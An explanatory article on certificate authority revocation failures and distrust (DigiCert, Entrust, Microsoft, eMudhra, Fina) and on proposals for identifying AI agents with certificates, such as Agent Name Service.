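In 2024 certificate authorities (CAs) and their customers resisted the browser makers' rules on revoking certificates. DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, had to revoke more than 83,000 certificates within a day, and one customer won a court order to stop it. Chrome, Firefox and Safari stopped trusting Entrust, another well-known CA, after it repeatedly revoked faulty certificates late. A year later Microsoft, which runs its own root program, missed the deadline to revoke about 75 million certificates.

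### The 24-hour and five-day rules

The Baseline Requirements, the common rules for website certificates, give a CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate in the most dangerous cases (see the section *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*). For example, the deadline applies if a customer reports that it never authorized a certificate, or if the CA learns that it can't rely on its check of who controls the domain.

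For most other faults, such as breaking a technical rule or not matching the CA's own policy document, the CA has five days to revoke the certificate. The CA/Browser Forum (2018) introduced the five-day period through a ballot that Wayne Thayer of Mozilla proposed. Before that, CAs had 24 hours for every fault. Certificates that last only a few days are exempt because they expire so soon.

The deadlines are short because a CA that got a check wrong can't tell which of its certificates an attacker holds. *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system* (Ladd, 2024) opened a discussion of the deadlines on Mozilla's mailing list. Matt Palmer, a regular participant there, compared revocation to suspending a reckless driver's license, which authorities do without waiting for an accident. He argued that the rules are the agreed description of how to make a safe certificate, so anyone who wants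 to keep a certificate made some other way must prove it is safe.

### The missing underscore

DigiCert (2024) describes a check in which a customer proves control of a domain by adding a record to the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. DigiCert supplies a random value, such as x7k2. The customer creates a record at _x7k2.shop.example, and DigiCert looks it up. The name must begin with an underscore.

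The underscore matters because some services let anyone create a name under a domain they own, such as alice.dyn.example. These services can refuse names that begin with an underscore, so none of their users can pass the check for dyn.example itself. If a CA doesn't require the underscore, an attacker can sign up for x7k2.dyn.example and obtain a certificate for the whole service.

DigiCert's older software added the underscore automatically. The company began rebuilding its systems in 2019, but one path through the new software left the underscore out, and no later step checked for it. According to Rowley in *DigiCert*, the company's incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker, engineers accidentally fixed the fault in 2024 while simplifying how the system generated random values. DigiCert learned what had happened only after an outsider reported a problem.

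The report counted 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. Some had probably been validated correctly, but DigiCert had not recorded which checks included the underscore, so it had to revoke them all. Censys' *The DigiCert DCV Bug* (2024) found 33,201 of the certificates in use on the public web on 30 July.

DigiCert told the public that the underscore kept a random value from matching a real name by chance, and that the odds of such a match were "practically negligible". A participant on the bug tracker pointed out that the real danger was an attacker registering the value on purpose. DigiCert had thus played down a serious flaw while asking its customers to fix it urgently.

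### Alegeus goes to court

DigiCert announced the fault early on 29 July 2024 and said it expected to revoke the affected certificates on time. It then took about 20 hours to list them and email the customers. Some customers thought the email was phishing, and others never saw it. Operators of telecom networks, cloud services and healthcare systems told DigiCert that they could not replace their certificates within a day without interrupting service.

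On the morning of 30 July, Alegeus, which runs a payment platform for health benefits in the United States, asked a federal court in Utah for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can grant after hearing only one side. According to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), Alegeus said that it had to coordinate the change with hundreds of clients, and that its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. It also argued that millions of people would suffer if the certificates stopped working and that a week's delay would not harm DigiCert, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025).

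The judge granted the order about an hour after Alegeus filed. It barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates for seven days or until a hearing, whichever came first. Alegeus had given the court its main contract with DigiCert, which didn't discuss revocation. It had not included DigiCert's terms of use, which the contract incorporated by reference and which allowed DigiCert to revoke without notice. No one represented website visitors, whom the revocation deadline is meant to protect.

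### Who had authority at each hour

Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, a separate report on the delay, gives the times of the main decisions.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the fault and accepts that the 24-hour rule applies | DigiCert, under the Forum's rules |
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert notifies customers and starts counting the 24 hours | DigiCert, though critics said the clock had started earlier |
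| 30 July, 18:50 | The court forbids the revocation of 72 certificates | The judge |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert allows delays until 3 August | DigiCert, after talking to root programs |
| 1 August | DigiCert postpones revocation for everyone who has not finished replacing certificates | DigiCert |
| 3 August | The court lifts its order, and DigiCert finishes revoking | The judge, at the request of both companies |

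No root program formally granted an extension. Google told DigiCert that Google had no authority to make exceptions to the Forum's rules and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. But Google also said that this delay would not by itself lead to sanctions. That came close to permission, because a CA about to miss a deadline most needs to know whether Chrome will remove it.

The court order covered fewer than one in a thousand of the certificates. On the mailing list, one participant, Tyrel, argued that DigiCert should have revoked all the others on time. Another, Mike Shaver, thought it was reasonable to pause while the lawyers interpreted the order. Neither argument settles what to do about a hospital that needs two more days. DigiCert had a good reason to give such customers more time, but it had no way to identify them.

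DigiCert rejected every request for a delay until the afternoon of 30 July and kept no record of the reasons. It then invited customers to email their "exceptional circumstances", a term that nobody had defined (DigiCert, 2024). The requests overwhelmed its staff, and DigiCert extended the deadline to 3 August for everyone.

The order also applied only to DigiCert, and an order against an issuer does not oblige anyone else to accept its certificates. Google and Mozilla could still have blocked the 72 certificates in their own browsers, as Google does with other certificates through the blocklist it sends to Chrome.

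The case worried other CAs because more customers might sue if a court order cost less than replacing their certificates. The Forum's slides suggested that CAs prepare a standard legal response, be required to oppose such orders, and perhaps publish the names of customers who seek them. Tim Callan of Sectigo, a competing CA, wanted DigiCert to refuse future business from any customer that went to court to block a revocation. DigiCert replied that this would punish customers for using their legal rights. Its lawyers also advised that courts would not enforce a contract that barred a customer from suing. Clearer contracts could help a CA get an order lifted quickly, but a judge could still grant one before hearing from the CA.

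### Entrust's small errors and repeated promises

DigiCert had reason to fear revoking certificates late, because Google had announced a month earlier that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. Entrust's errors were mostly minor. In March 2024 it acknowledged that more than 26,000 of its Extended Validation certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. The missing link put nobody in danger, and Entrust at first kept issuing such certificates and declined to revoke them. Another incident that spring began with misplaced text in one of Entrust's policy documents.

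After missing revocation deadlines in 2020, Entrust promised to plan for meeting them, but it missed them again in 2024. Palmer contrasted Entrust with Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that had once failed to revoke millions of certificates on time. Let's Encrypt responded by building a tool that any CA could use to replace certificates automatically, while Entrust, as Palmer remembered it, had only promised to try harder.

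Google cited "a pattern of compliance failures, unmet improvement commitments" and a lack of measurable progress. Mozilla announced its own decision on 31 July, the day after the court's order against DigiCert, and Apple decided separately. All three chose to distrust Entrust certificates issued after a cut-off date, which was 11 November 2024 for Chrome, 15 November for Apple and 30 November for Mozilla.

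Certificates that Entrust had issued before the cut-offs kept working until they expired, which could take up to 398 days under the rules at the time. Website owners could even buy a new one just before the deadline. Google acknowledged this in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), which announced the same treatment for two other CAs, but pointed out that owners would eventually have to change CAs. Hardman describes emergency migrations at large companies, and there were hundreds of thousands of active certificates to replace. But customers had months to replace them, so Entrust's removal disrupted them less than revocation within five days would have.

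Entrust kept selling certificates for a time, with another CA issuing them. In January 2025 it agreed to sell its public certificate business to Sectigo, much as Symantec had sold its own to DigiCert.

### Microsoft's typo

Microsoft runs both a CA and the Windows root store. In July 2024 its CA published a policy document that wrongly described one technical setting in its certificates. The setting in the certificates had always been correct, but under the five-day rule a CA must revoke certificates that don't match its policy. When an outside researcher reported the mismatch on 25 April 2025, it affected 100.3 million certificates, about 75.4 million of which were still valid.

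Microsoft PKI Services, the company's CA, missed the deadline and did not report this until 9 May. It could replace more than 99% of the certificates from a central system, and customers had already stopped using over 90% of them. But revoking them all at once would have produced revocation lists of more than 600 megabytes, which some software could not have processed. Microsoft therefore planned to revoke in weekly batches from 28 May to 15 November. By late August it had revoked 7.6 million certificates, while 36.9 million had expired before it got to them.

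A participant on the bug tracker asked whether Microsoft expected to remain trusted, given that Entrust's removal had started with a similar event. Google and Mozilla asked Microsoft many detailed questions, but through August neither set a cut-off date. Microsoft's schedule for revoking its certificates ran for almost six months, whereas Google had announced its decision on Entrust less than four months after the missing links came to light.

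Entrust's record of broken promises explains part of this difference. Microsoft, by contrast, published weekly figures and gave dates for most of its repairs. Microsoft had still prepared poorly. It knew that its revocation lists could grow too large but did not start work on splitting them until November 2024. It also had no spare intermediate certificates that older devices would accept, so it could not simply move its customers and revoke the old intermediates.

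Microsoft's two roles did overlap in one respect, because it kept each revocation list below 10 megabytes partly on the recommendation of its own root program. Google replied that several CAs had larger lists, one of them over 99 megabytes, and that it knew of no resulting problems. A higher limit would have let Microsoft revoke many more certificates each week, though not all of them.

Google and Mozilla more likely went easy on Microsoft because of its size, as they did with Symantec, than because it runs a root store. A small CA could not have used Microsoft's excuse, because its revocation lists would never have grown to 600 megabytes.

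### Strict deadlines or proportionate ones

One commenter compared revoking Microsoft's certificates to recalling washing machines because of a typo in the manual. The comparison is fair because revocation would have protected nobody from the typo and could have interrupted services people relied on.

A reader of the blog post about Alegeus questioned the risk of leaving its certificates alone for a few days. The underscore flaw was dangerous because a certificate might have gone to the wrong person, and Alegeus had told a court that its certificates were its own. The risk was probably very small. But a CA would have to establish ownership for thousands of customers within a day, and DigiCert couldn't even read all their emails.

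*Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), on the blog Unmitigated Risk, argues for holding CAs to the rules even when a fault seems harmless, and criticizes CAs that ask root programs for permission to fail. Sectigo's *Understanding deliberate delayed revocation* rejects any intentional delay, but Sectigo competes with the CAs it criticizes.

DigiCert's experience supports the strict view. The company misjudged how dangerous its own flaw was, so it would have been a poor judge of whether the flaw deserved an exception. Once it granted some delays, it was flooded with requests, many from customers whose only reason was that they needed more time. A CA under pressure from paying customers will tend to treat their circumstances as exceptional.

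Outages still cause harm, and many customers will find it absurd that a rule treats a typo much like a failed security check. Exceptions should therefore be settled before an emergency. Ryan Dickson of Google suggested that a CA could verify a domain by several independent methods when it issues a certificate. If one method later proved faulty, the certificate could remain valid on the basis of the others. DigiCert's customers would then not have needed extensions, and nobody would have had to judge their reasons for requesting them.

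Mozilla has proposed separating revocations for security problems, such as stolen keys and failed checks, from those for administrative changes, such as replacing an old certificate (Wilson, 2026, *Mozilla News*). The main aim is to help browsers enforce the revocations that matter. The proposal counts all misissuance as a security problem, so it would not necessarily have helped Microsoft. A sensible addition would be a separate class, with a longer deadline, for errors that exist only in a CA's paperwork.

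### Drills, automatic replacement and shorter lifetimes

CAs now have to prepare for large revocations. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) passed with 29 CAs in favor and no votes against. Entrust, which still had a vote, abstained. The ballot added a section to the Baseline Requirements, *Mass Revocation Plans*, that requires every CA to have a detailed plan, test it each year and improve it after each test. CAs can keep their plans private but must let auditors see them.

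Mozilla had considered going further by having CAs revoke some working certificates at random for practice. In *MRSP 3.0*, a discussion of Mozilla's policy, a CA objected that its contracts did not allow this. The CA wrote that if Mozilla wanted to end late revocation, it should say plainly that it would remove CAs for revoking late, starting with the first offense. The main advantage of a drill on live certificates is that it would test customers as well as the CA, since slow customers caused most of DigiCert's delay. But it would also cause some of the outages that the drills are meant to prevent.

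DigiCert now runs monthly unannounced exercises in which staff must produce a list of affected certificates within six hours. It has promised not to delay revocation beyond the deadlines again. It announced that from 15 September 2026 its new certificates would point to smaller revocation lists, of at most about 9.5 megabytes each, so that a large revocation wouldn't create one enormous file.

Faster lists don't help customers who install certificates by hand, and DigiCert blamed its delay mainly on the lack of automation. Many servers already use the ACME protocol to obtain and renew certificates automatically, but they normally renew on a fixed schedule and may not detect an early revocation. Let's Encrypt's tool, ACME Renewal Information, lets a CA signal a server to renew early, so the server can install a new certificate before the CA revokes the old one. This works only if both the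 CA and the customer's software support it, and few did in 2024.

Shorter certificate lifetimes push customers to automate replacement. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which set the schedule for reducing lifetimes to 47 days by 2029, passed with 25 CAs in favor, none against and five abstaining. All four browser-side members that voted supported it. A company with thousands of servers can't reasonably replace every certificate by hand eight times a year. Automating the work also helps it cope with an unexpected revocation.

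The same schedule limits how long a CA can reuse a check of who controls a domain, eventually to 10 days. DigiCert's faulty checks went unnoticed for about five years. By 2029, certificates based on a faulty check would expire within about two months after the CA fixed the fault, even if it revoked none of them. The 24-hour revocation rule will still be needed when keys are stolen.

Microsoft planned to make 47 days its default certificate lifetime from March 2026, three years early, but to let customers ask for up to 200 days. It expected customers responsible for about 35% of its certificates to need another six to 18 months to adapt.

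Some CAs still miss revocation deadlines. wangjiatai (2025) reported in *SHECA* that the Chinese CA SHECA had not finished a revocation due on 13 October 2025 and had moved the date to 21 October. In March 2026, Mozilla listed three late revocations among 75 compliance cases.

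## eMudhra in 2026: fast distrust and the users it did not reach

In 2024 and 2025 certificate authorities (CAs) missed revocation deadlines, often for certificates with faults that endangered nobody. In October 2026 browser makers faced an emergency because anyone could work out eight private keys belonging to the Indian CA eMudhra. Firefox and Chrome blocked the keys the same day. Many programs outside the browser kept accepting them until somebody installed an update. In one case Apple took more than three weeks to supply that update.

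### Eight keys below 256

eMudhra won the browsers' trust in 2018, according to MK, in *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm, became part of the internet's trust list*. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, describes it as one of the only Indian root CAs that the major browsers accepted. On 30 April 2025 it generated keys for 24 new intermediate certificates. Eight of those keys were weak, as Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, reports. Six were for website certificates and two for certificates that show who made a piece of software.

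A private key of this type is a secret number, d. The owner calculates the public key, a point on a curve, by adding together d copies of a published starting point, G. If d is a random number more than 100 digits long, nobody can work backwards from the public key to d. But all eight of eMudhra's private keys were below 256, and one was 4. An attacker could find each key by calculating G, 2G, 3G and so on until a result matched the public key in the certificate. The researcher Scott Helme recovered the keys on a laptop in less than a second.

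After a break-in like the one at DigiNotar, investigators can at least ask who got in and when. But Helme pointed out that nobody had to steal eMudhra's keys, because they were effectively public from the day the certificates existed. The problem went unreported for almost 18 months.

*Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes eMudhra's preliminary explanation. Some customers wanted the keys kept in the United States and Europe, so the company planned to copy them to data centers there. It approved adding a rehearsal of the transfer to its usual procedure. After generating each key, staff would encrypt it, decrypt it and load it back into the hardware security module. Because of a flaw in the script, the reloaded key was different from the original and much weaker. The module then held both keys under the same label, and eMudhra made its certificates from the weaker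 one. It sent the same weak keys to Sectigo, which cross-signed all eight in May.

Hochstein finds it ironic that a customer's security requirement and a test together created the flaw. eMudhra hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate.

### What earlier checks had missed

A warning sign appeared within a month. On 29 May 2025, eMudhra published revocation lists for six new intermediates, signed with keys that did not match the certificates. According to the company's report on Mozilla Bugzilla, an outsider noticed the mismatch, and eMudhra blamed a manual process and published corrected lists. It had probably signed the first lists with the strong keys while the certificates contained the weak ones. If so, its staff must have found the second set of keys when they corrected the lists, and should have asked why it existed.

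Other checks focused on records. According to another Mozilla Bugzilla report, Google's root program found in November 2025 that eMudhra had taken more than two months to enter some 2024 certificates in the Common CA Database, although Google's policy allowed seven days. In December, eMudhra corrected the addresses of its revocation lists in the same database, which didn't match those in its certificates. Mozilla Bugzilla's *CRL URL Mismatch Between CCADB Disclosure and Issued Certificates* attributes the differences to how the addresses were written, and all of them led to the right files.

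One earlier problem did concern keys. In *Key Blocking Mechanism Fails to Validate Historical Public Key Reuse*, naveen.ml writes that Google had found that eMudhra's system for refusing compromised keys overlooked certificates from before September 2024. But that system looked for keys already reported as compromised, so even if it had worked correctly, it would have accepted the new ones.

At least one of the yearly audits that Google requires should have covered the months after the key ceremony. But an auditor tests only samples and mainly checks whether staff followed an approved procedure. eMudhra's staff had approval for the change, so the paperwork could have been in order even though the keys were worthless.

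### From the report to eMudhra's exit

A researcher who goes by Wayne found the weak keys on Saturday, 17 October 2026, while running a check on the Common CA Database. As proof, Wayne used each key to sign the message "We have a problem here". The report reached Chrome's root program at 18:05 UTC, according to Google, and Mozilla at 20:06. Jackson says in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59, less than three hours after it received the report. Google blocked the keys in Chrome the same day. Both browsers' blocklists take effect without an update or a restart.

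eMudhra revoked the eight certificates within 14 hours of the report. Apple blocked them on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

Because of Sectigo's cross-signatures, each weak key had two certificates, one leading to eMudhra's root and the other to a Sectigo root. Google blocked the keys rather than particular certificates, so each block covered both paths. After DigiNotar, browser makers had needed further updates to close such alternative paths.

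The block also caused little disruption. eMudhra said that none of the eight intermediates had issued publicly trusted certificates to websites or individuals, although it had earlier said that one of them had gone into production. Browser makers therefore avoided the choice DigiCert faced in 2024, when it had to weigh the danger against the harm to thousands of honest websites.

Removing a root was more disruptive. By 20 October, when Mozilla made the incident public, several people had independently recovered the keys and some had said so openly. Mozilla removed emSign ECC Root CA - G3, the root that had signed the weak intermediates, from its root store. Jackson explained that the blocklist was enough to protect Firefox, but that other software copies Mozilla's root store without using the blocklist. eMudhra estimated that its customers had to replace about 30,000 certificates, so they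 bore much of the burden of protecting programs that had no better way to block a key. This was justified because the customers could buy new certificates within days, while the users of those programs could not tell that they were at risk.

On 21 October, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued a warning about the eight intermediates (Kumar, *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*, 2026). The government also ordered an investigation (Hindustan Times, *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes*, 2026). The next day, eMudhra's board decided to leave the global website certificate business, and the company's shares fell 20% (Free Press Journal, *eMudhra Exits Global SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Security Flaw*, 2026).

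eMudhra apologized and offered its customers certificates from Sectigo. Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) adds that it promised to keep its revocation services running until all its website certificates had expired or customers had replaced them. This matters because the old certificates still need someone who can revoke them.

Chrome planned to drop the same root on 27 October. Some site owners did not switch in time. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) links to complaints that two Indian government sites would not load because the connection was not secure. The sites were tec.gov.in, which belongs to the telecommunications department's engineering center, and udyamregistration.gov.in, where small businesses register with the state. Anyone who followed CERT-In's advice never to click past certificate warnings could not use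 the sites until the government installed new certificates.

### The remaining root

Mozilla at first left eMudhra's other root, emSign Root CA - G1, in place. But Wayne had raised questions about a revocation list for that root, which eMudhra said it had re-signed with the flawed keys. Google and others asked eMudhra how it generated and managed its keys in general. In its written reply to Google, eMudhra said staff had created the duplicate keys during the rehearsal without understanding that they contained different data.

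That reply described the mistake but did not rule out others. If staff could certify the wrong key eight times and not notice for 18 months, they might have mishandled other keys too. The Chrome Root Program was not satisfied and set 16 November as its cut-off for new certificates under the G1 root. The cut-off applies only in Chrome 153 and later. Google said it might act sooner, or remove the root, if it found further risks.

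Google had no proof that anything was wrong with the G1 root's own key, but a CA that has just certified eight guessable keys should have to show that its other keys are safe. The cut-off did little harm to eMudhra's business because the company had already decided to stop selling website certificates.

### Software that had to wait

Dennis Jackson of Mozilla also published *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026), a web page that let people test their own software and tracked which programs had a fix. The table combines the page's findings with the date of Apple's later fix.

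| Software | How the fix arrives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox and Chrome | Automatic blocklist | Protected on 17 October |
| Apple devices | Apple's own block | Protected on 19 October, except for some command-line tools |
| Microsoft's systems | Microsoft's own block | Protected on 20 October |
| Go, Rust and Python's certifi package | New version, which developers or operators must install | Fix available |
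| Electron, a framework for desktop apps | New version, which each app's maker must adopt | Fix available |
| Ubuntu servers and desktops | System update | Fix available |
| Node.js and Composer, a tool for PHP | New version | Fix pending on Jackson's list |
| Command-line tools in macOS | System update | Fixed on 9 November |

Python programs, for example, often rely on certifi, a package that contains a copy of Mozilla's root store. Nobody can send those programs an urgent block. Each program's operator has to install the new version of certifi, and may not know the old one is there. Some Rust programs have the list of roots built in, so the developer must rebuild the program and every user must replace it.

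Protection could also differ between programs on the same computer. Macs blocked the weak intermediates from 19 October, so Safari would have refused a forged certificate that relied on them. The Mac's built-in curl, a tool for fetching web pages, would have accepted it because curl read a separate file of trusted roots and did not check revocation.

Similarly, Chrome's blocklist on Android protects Chrome, but other apps on the phone normally use the system's root store. One person complained to Mozilla that Android still allowed an eMudhra certificate, but Mozilla closed the complaint as invalid.

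Jackson's advice to root store maintainers depended on what their software could do. Software that reliably checked revocation, and refused to connect if the check failed, needed no change because eMudhra had revoked the certificates. Jackson advised other maintainers to block the intermediates at once if their software could block them individually, and otherwise to consider removing the roots. But removing eMudhra's root left the cross-signed route open in software that still trusted the Sectigo root. Jackson's instructions for several versions of Linux therefore removed both roots, with a warning that only experts should try this.

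AI agents usually connect through libraries like these rather than through a browser. In the days after the report, a purchasing agent could have sent its login token to someone posing as a supplier, even though its owner's browser would have refused the same forged website.

It is hard to say whether anyone attacked such software. eMudhra and CERT-In knew of no misuse. Hindustan Times reported that an attack on people using the main browsers would have come to light, presumably because of Certificate Transparency. But programs that don't require proof of logging would have accepted an unlogged forged certificate, which would have left no public trace. The lack of known misuse is therefore reassuring about browsers but only weak evidence that servers were not attacked.

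After the news broke, Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) looked for attempts to exploit the keys. AiSeek's summary of that work, *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026), explains that the 22,000 figure counts attempted connections over one week, not attackers or victims. Some attempts may have been harmless, because Jackson's page invited people to test their software with certificates from the weak intermediates.

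### Fina, a CA that only Microsoft trusted

All four large root programs had trusted eMudhra and had to withdraw that trust. Microsoft's program, but not those of Chrome, Firefox and Safari, also trusted Fina, the Croatian CA that issued unauthorized certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 (Hurst, Unmitigated Risk, 2025). Those certificates endangered people using Edge and other Windows programs that rely on Microsoft's root store.

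Computers use Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 service to look up the addresses of websites over an encrypted connection. An attacker with a Fina certificate would also have had to divert the victim's traffic, but Hurst notes that such diversions happen regularly. The attacker could then have answered the lookups and sent the victim to the wrong servers. Programs that contact the service by name, as browsers typically do, would have rejected a certificate that listed only 1.1.1.1.

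Fina had only about 201 unexpired certificates, and Hurst argues that it clearly failed Microsoft's requirement that a CA offer broad value to Windows customers. A small CA can still be very important to one country's public services, but in that case Microsoft could have limited the names for which Windows accepted Fina's certificates instead of accepting them for any domain.

Hurst also suggests shorter lifetimes. Two of Fina's unauthorized certificates were issued in May 2025 and were still valid on 3 September. Let's Encrypt issues certificates for IP addresses that last about six days, and Google's limit is ten days. If the common rules had required such short lifetimes of every CA, Fina's two certificates would have expired within days.

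Separate root stores kept Fina's mistake from affecting most browsers, but they also slowed the response to eMudhra because each company and project had to remove the weak keys from its own software.

### Publishing evidence of the code that signed

Hurst's more ambitious proposal, on Unmitigated Risk, is that a CA should publish evidence of the code behind each certificate. The proposal relies on attestation, in which hardware signs a statement identifying the program it is running. Hurst would divide a CA's work between two programs, each in a protected area of a processor. The first would check the customer's identity and the CA's policy, then authorize the request. The second would verify the first program's attestation, confirm that the authorization is recent and within the rules, and sign the certificate. A separate device would release the signing key only to a publicly listed version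 of the second program.

Ideally the CA would also publish its source code, so anyone could rebuild the programs and compare them with the attestation. Each certificate would come with a record of the code, the policy and the proof of identity that led to it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute already does something similar: a user's device checks what software a server is running before it accepts the server.

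A system like this could have stopped Fina from issuing the certificates for 1.1.1.1. A program that required proof of control over that address would not have received it, because Cloudflare had not requested the certificates. But anyone relying on the evidence would have to trust the hardware's maker.

Hurst's design would have done less to prevent eMudhra's mistake, because it covers the signing of customers' certificates, and eMudhra went wrong when generating the keys for its intermediates. A CA could extend the design to key generation, but attestation proves only which script ran, not whether the script was correct. eMudhra had approved the change, so the faulty script could still have produced valid attestation. Publishing the script beforehand would have given outsiders a chance to spot the error. A signed record of each new key might also have shown that the key in the certificate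 was not the one eMudhra had first generated.

The evidence would have been more useful after 17 October, when Google wanted to know whether eMudhra's other keys were safe and had little information beyond eMudhra's own answers. Records made when each key was generated could have shown which script produced it, and Google could have used them to decide about the G1 root.

A much simpler test would have caught the weak keys in 2025. Trying every number below 256 takes less than a second, and Sectigo could have done it before it cross-signed the keys. Root programs could run the same test on every new intermediate that CAs enter in the Common CA Database, where Wayne found these eight. Such a test finds only weaknesses that somebody thought to look for, but guessable keys are an obvious one.

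## Why the web's roots will not identify agents, and what is proposed instead

A company that receives an order from another company's AI agent could check the agent's certificate much as a browser checks a website's. Public certificate authorities (CAs) have sold certificates that a visitor could present in this way, but they are withdrawing them because Google wants the roots in Chrome's root store to serve only websites. Several groups have proposed replacements, some designed for agents. Most of these proposals specify in detail how to issue credentials but not who would remove a careless issuer.

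### Certificates for the visitor

When someone opens a bank's website, normally only the bank presents a certificate. In client authentication, the server also requests a certificate from the visitor and checks it the way a browser checks the bank's. Two programs can identify each other this way without a password or an API key.

A certificate lists the purposes it is valid for, such as identifying a server, identifying a visitor or signing software. For years, public CAs issued ordinary website certificates that were valid for identifying both servers and visitors. A manufacturer could therefore have given its purchasing agent a certificate for agents.manufacturer.example, and a supplier that trusted the public CAs could have checked it without prior arrangement.

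Ryan Hurst, writing on Unmitigated Risk, thinks most companies that used public certificates to identify visitors didn't need them. A company can run a private CA for its own machines and exchange root certificates with a few known partners. Hurst sees a gap only where a company can't know in advance who will connect. Companies now fill that gap with API keys, access tokens and lists of permitted network addresses, all of which have well-known weaknesses. An agent that shops among hundreds of suppliers falls into this gap.

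### Chrome limits its roots to websites

Under Google's current policy, published in February 2026, any new intermediate certificate that a CA registers in the Common CA Database on or after 15 June 2026 may serve only to identify websites. From 15 March 2027, the same limit applies to every new website certificate. Google had earlier planned to apply the limit to website certificates in June 2026, nine months sooner.

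When Google finds a violation, it sets a cut-off 90 days later, after which Chrome rejects new certificates from the offending hierarchy. Google has begun enforcing the rule. According to Mozilla Bugzilla's *Bug 2054448* (2026), Google told the CA Firmaprofesional on 10 July 2026 that some of its intermediates did not comply and listed six examples.

Under the policy, a CA can still issue certificates for visitors from a root outside Chrome's store, but the operator of each server then has to find that root and decide to trust it.

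Google had good reasons for the rule. The Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together* explains that CAs with several kinds of customer must balance competing requirements. Hurst's main example is payment terminals, which used certificates from the same roots as websites. The terminals still needed the SHA-1 hash function, which delayed the whole web's move to a safer one for years. WoSign issued its backdated certificates at the end of that transition.

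*Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* (Ristić, 2025) describes another case, discovered in 2012, in which attackers exploited a weak hash function in Microsoft's Terminal Services to make a certificate that could sign fake Windows updates. This worked only because Terminal Services and Windows updates relied on the same certificate hierarchy. Ristić suspects, though, that Google mainly wanted to change the rules for websites quickly, without waiting for anyone else.

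The change disrupted some business software. Cisco Expressway, which connects voice and video calls between networks, uses one certificate to identify itself both as a server and as a visitor. Ristić reports that Microsoft Teams and some Zoom customers were also affected, and that the usual advice was to renew certificates while it was still possible. CAs began making the change before Google's deadline. Sectigo stopped including the visitor purpose by default in September 2025, and DigiCert followed in October.

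Google consulted the CAs on the draft that introduced the rule. Chrome Root Program's *CA/Browser Forum F2F 64* (2025) reports that 19 CAs sent 98 comments. Google revised the draft, and eight CAs then sent 21 more. But the consultation did not include the companies whose equipment depended on the certificates, who were mostly the CAs' customers.

The rule may also weaken security outside the browser. Ristić points out that browsers, not the CA/Browser Forum's common rules, require CAs to log certificates publicly. If CAs move certificates that identify visitors to new roots, they may stop logging them, and a company could no longer find out that someone had obtained a certificate in its name.

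### A second rule, on 102 days' notice

On 3 December 2026 Google announced another change that applies to every CA. From 15 March 2027, Google intends Chrome to stop trusting CA keys that use P-256, a widely used elliptic curve (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). If any CA certificate in a website's chain has such a key, Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning, and the website's owner will have to get a new certificate from a CA with a different type of key. Google encourages owners to replace their own P-256 keys as well but does not require it.

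Google cited "increased urgency" in the move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. The affected CAs had not broken any rule, and Google said it had contacted all of them. Their customers got 102 days' notice, compared with about two years' notice for the limit on certificates for visitors.

Website owners can't do without Chrome's users, so one root program can set a deadline for nearly the whole web. This is useful in an emergency, because nobody has to negotiate with hundreds of companies.

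The systems proposed for agents have no equivalent. In their current texts, Agent Name Service uses P-256 as its default for signatures, and a draft certificate profile for agents uses it in its sample certificate. Chrome's decision does not bind either system, because their CAs don't need a place in Chrome's root store. If P-256 becomes unsafe for them too, somebody else will have to order the change and make sure every company carries it out.

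### Agent Name Service

Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to a domain name that its operator controls. It began in 2025 as a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised design, in which an agent's name combines its version number with its domain, as in ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com. A registration authority checks who controls the domain, arranges the certificates and records the registration in a public transparency log.

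Each agent has two certificates. The first is an ordinary website certificate for the domain, issued by a public CA. The second, an identity certificate, contains the agent's full name, including the version number. Public CAs can't issue it because the CA/Browser Forum's rules do not allow names in this format in website certificates, so a private CA that works for the registration authority does. Chrome's new rule therefore does not affect the identity certificate, but the Forum's limits on certificate lifetimes don't apply to it either.

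### One agent from registration to revocation

Courtney and colleagues follow an imaginary customer support agent that a company called Acme runs at support.example.com. Acme sends the registration authority a request for an identity certificate, along with the agent's domain, version number, and the addresses where other software can reach it. Acme keeps the private key throughout. The registration authority asks Acme to prove it controls the domain.

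Once Acme passes, the authority obtains the certificates and sends a signed record of the registration to the log, where nobody can alter the record. Acme then installs the certificates and publishes records under its domain that point to the log entry. In the example, the registration runs from 5 March to 5 October 2026.

Suppose the agent now contacts a courier's server to trace a parcel. The server asks for a certificate, and the agent presents its identity certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The courier checks the certificate against the private CA's root, which it must have installed beforehand. It can also check the log to see whether the agent's registration is still active. The courier then knows that version 1.5.0 of the agent at support.example.com is calling, but it still has to decide whether Acme may see information about that parcel.

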